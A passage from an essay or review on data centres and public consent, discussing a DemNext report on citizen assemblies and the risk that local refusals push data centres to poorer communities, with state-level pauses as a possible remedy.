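DemNext's *Data Centres Need a Social License to Operate* also argues for involving residents, and cites an assembly in New York City that discussed how to reuse data for the public good during the Covid-19 pandemic. It concludes that citizens can deal with technically and ethically complex questions if they have enough time, information and support. This is encouraging, but the writers worked on the New York project, so they are not neutral judges of it. The assembly also discussed data, and people may find it harder to deliberate calmly about a data centre next door.

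Even a good local vision can move the problem elsewhere. If Granville refuses a data centre, the company may build it in a poorer town with weaker rules. Mahoney writes that data centres are already more likely to be in communities of color. A state government could prevent some of this. Ruddock reports that the incoming governors of Georgia and Maine have called for a pause in construction, during which a state could bring towns together to discuss how many data centres they would accept, where, and on what terms. The towns would still have no say over what companies train in them.
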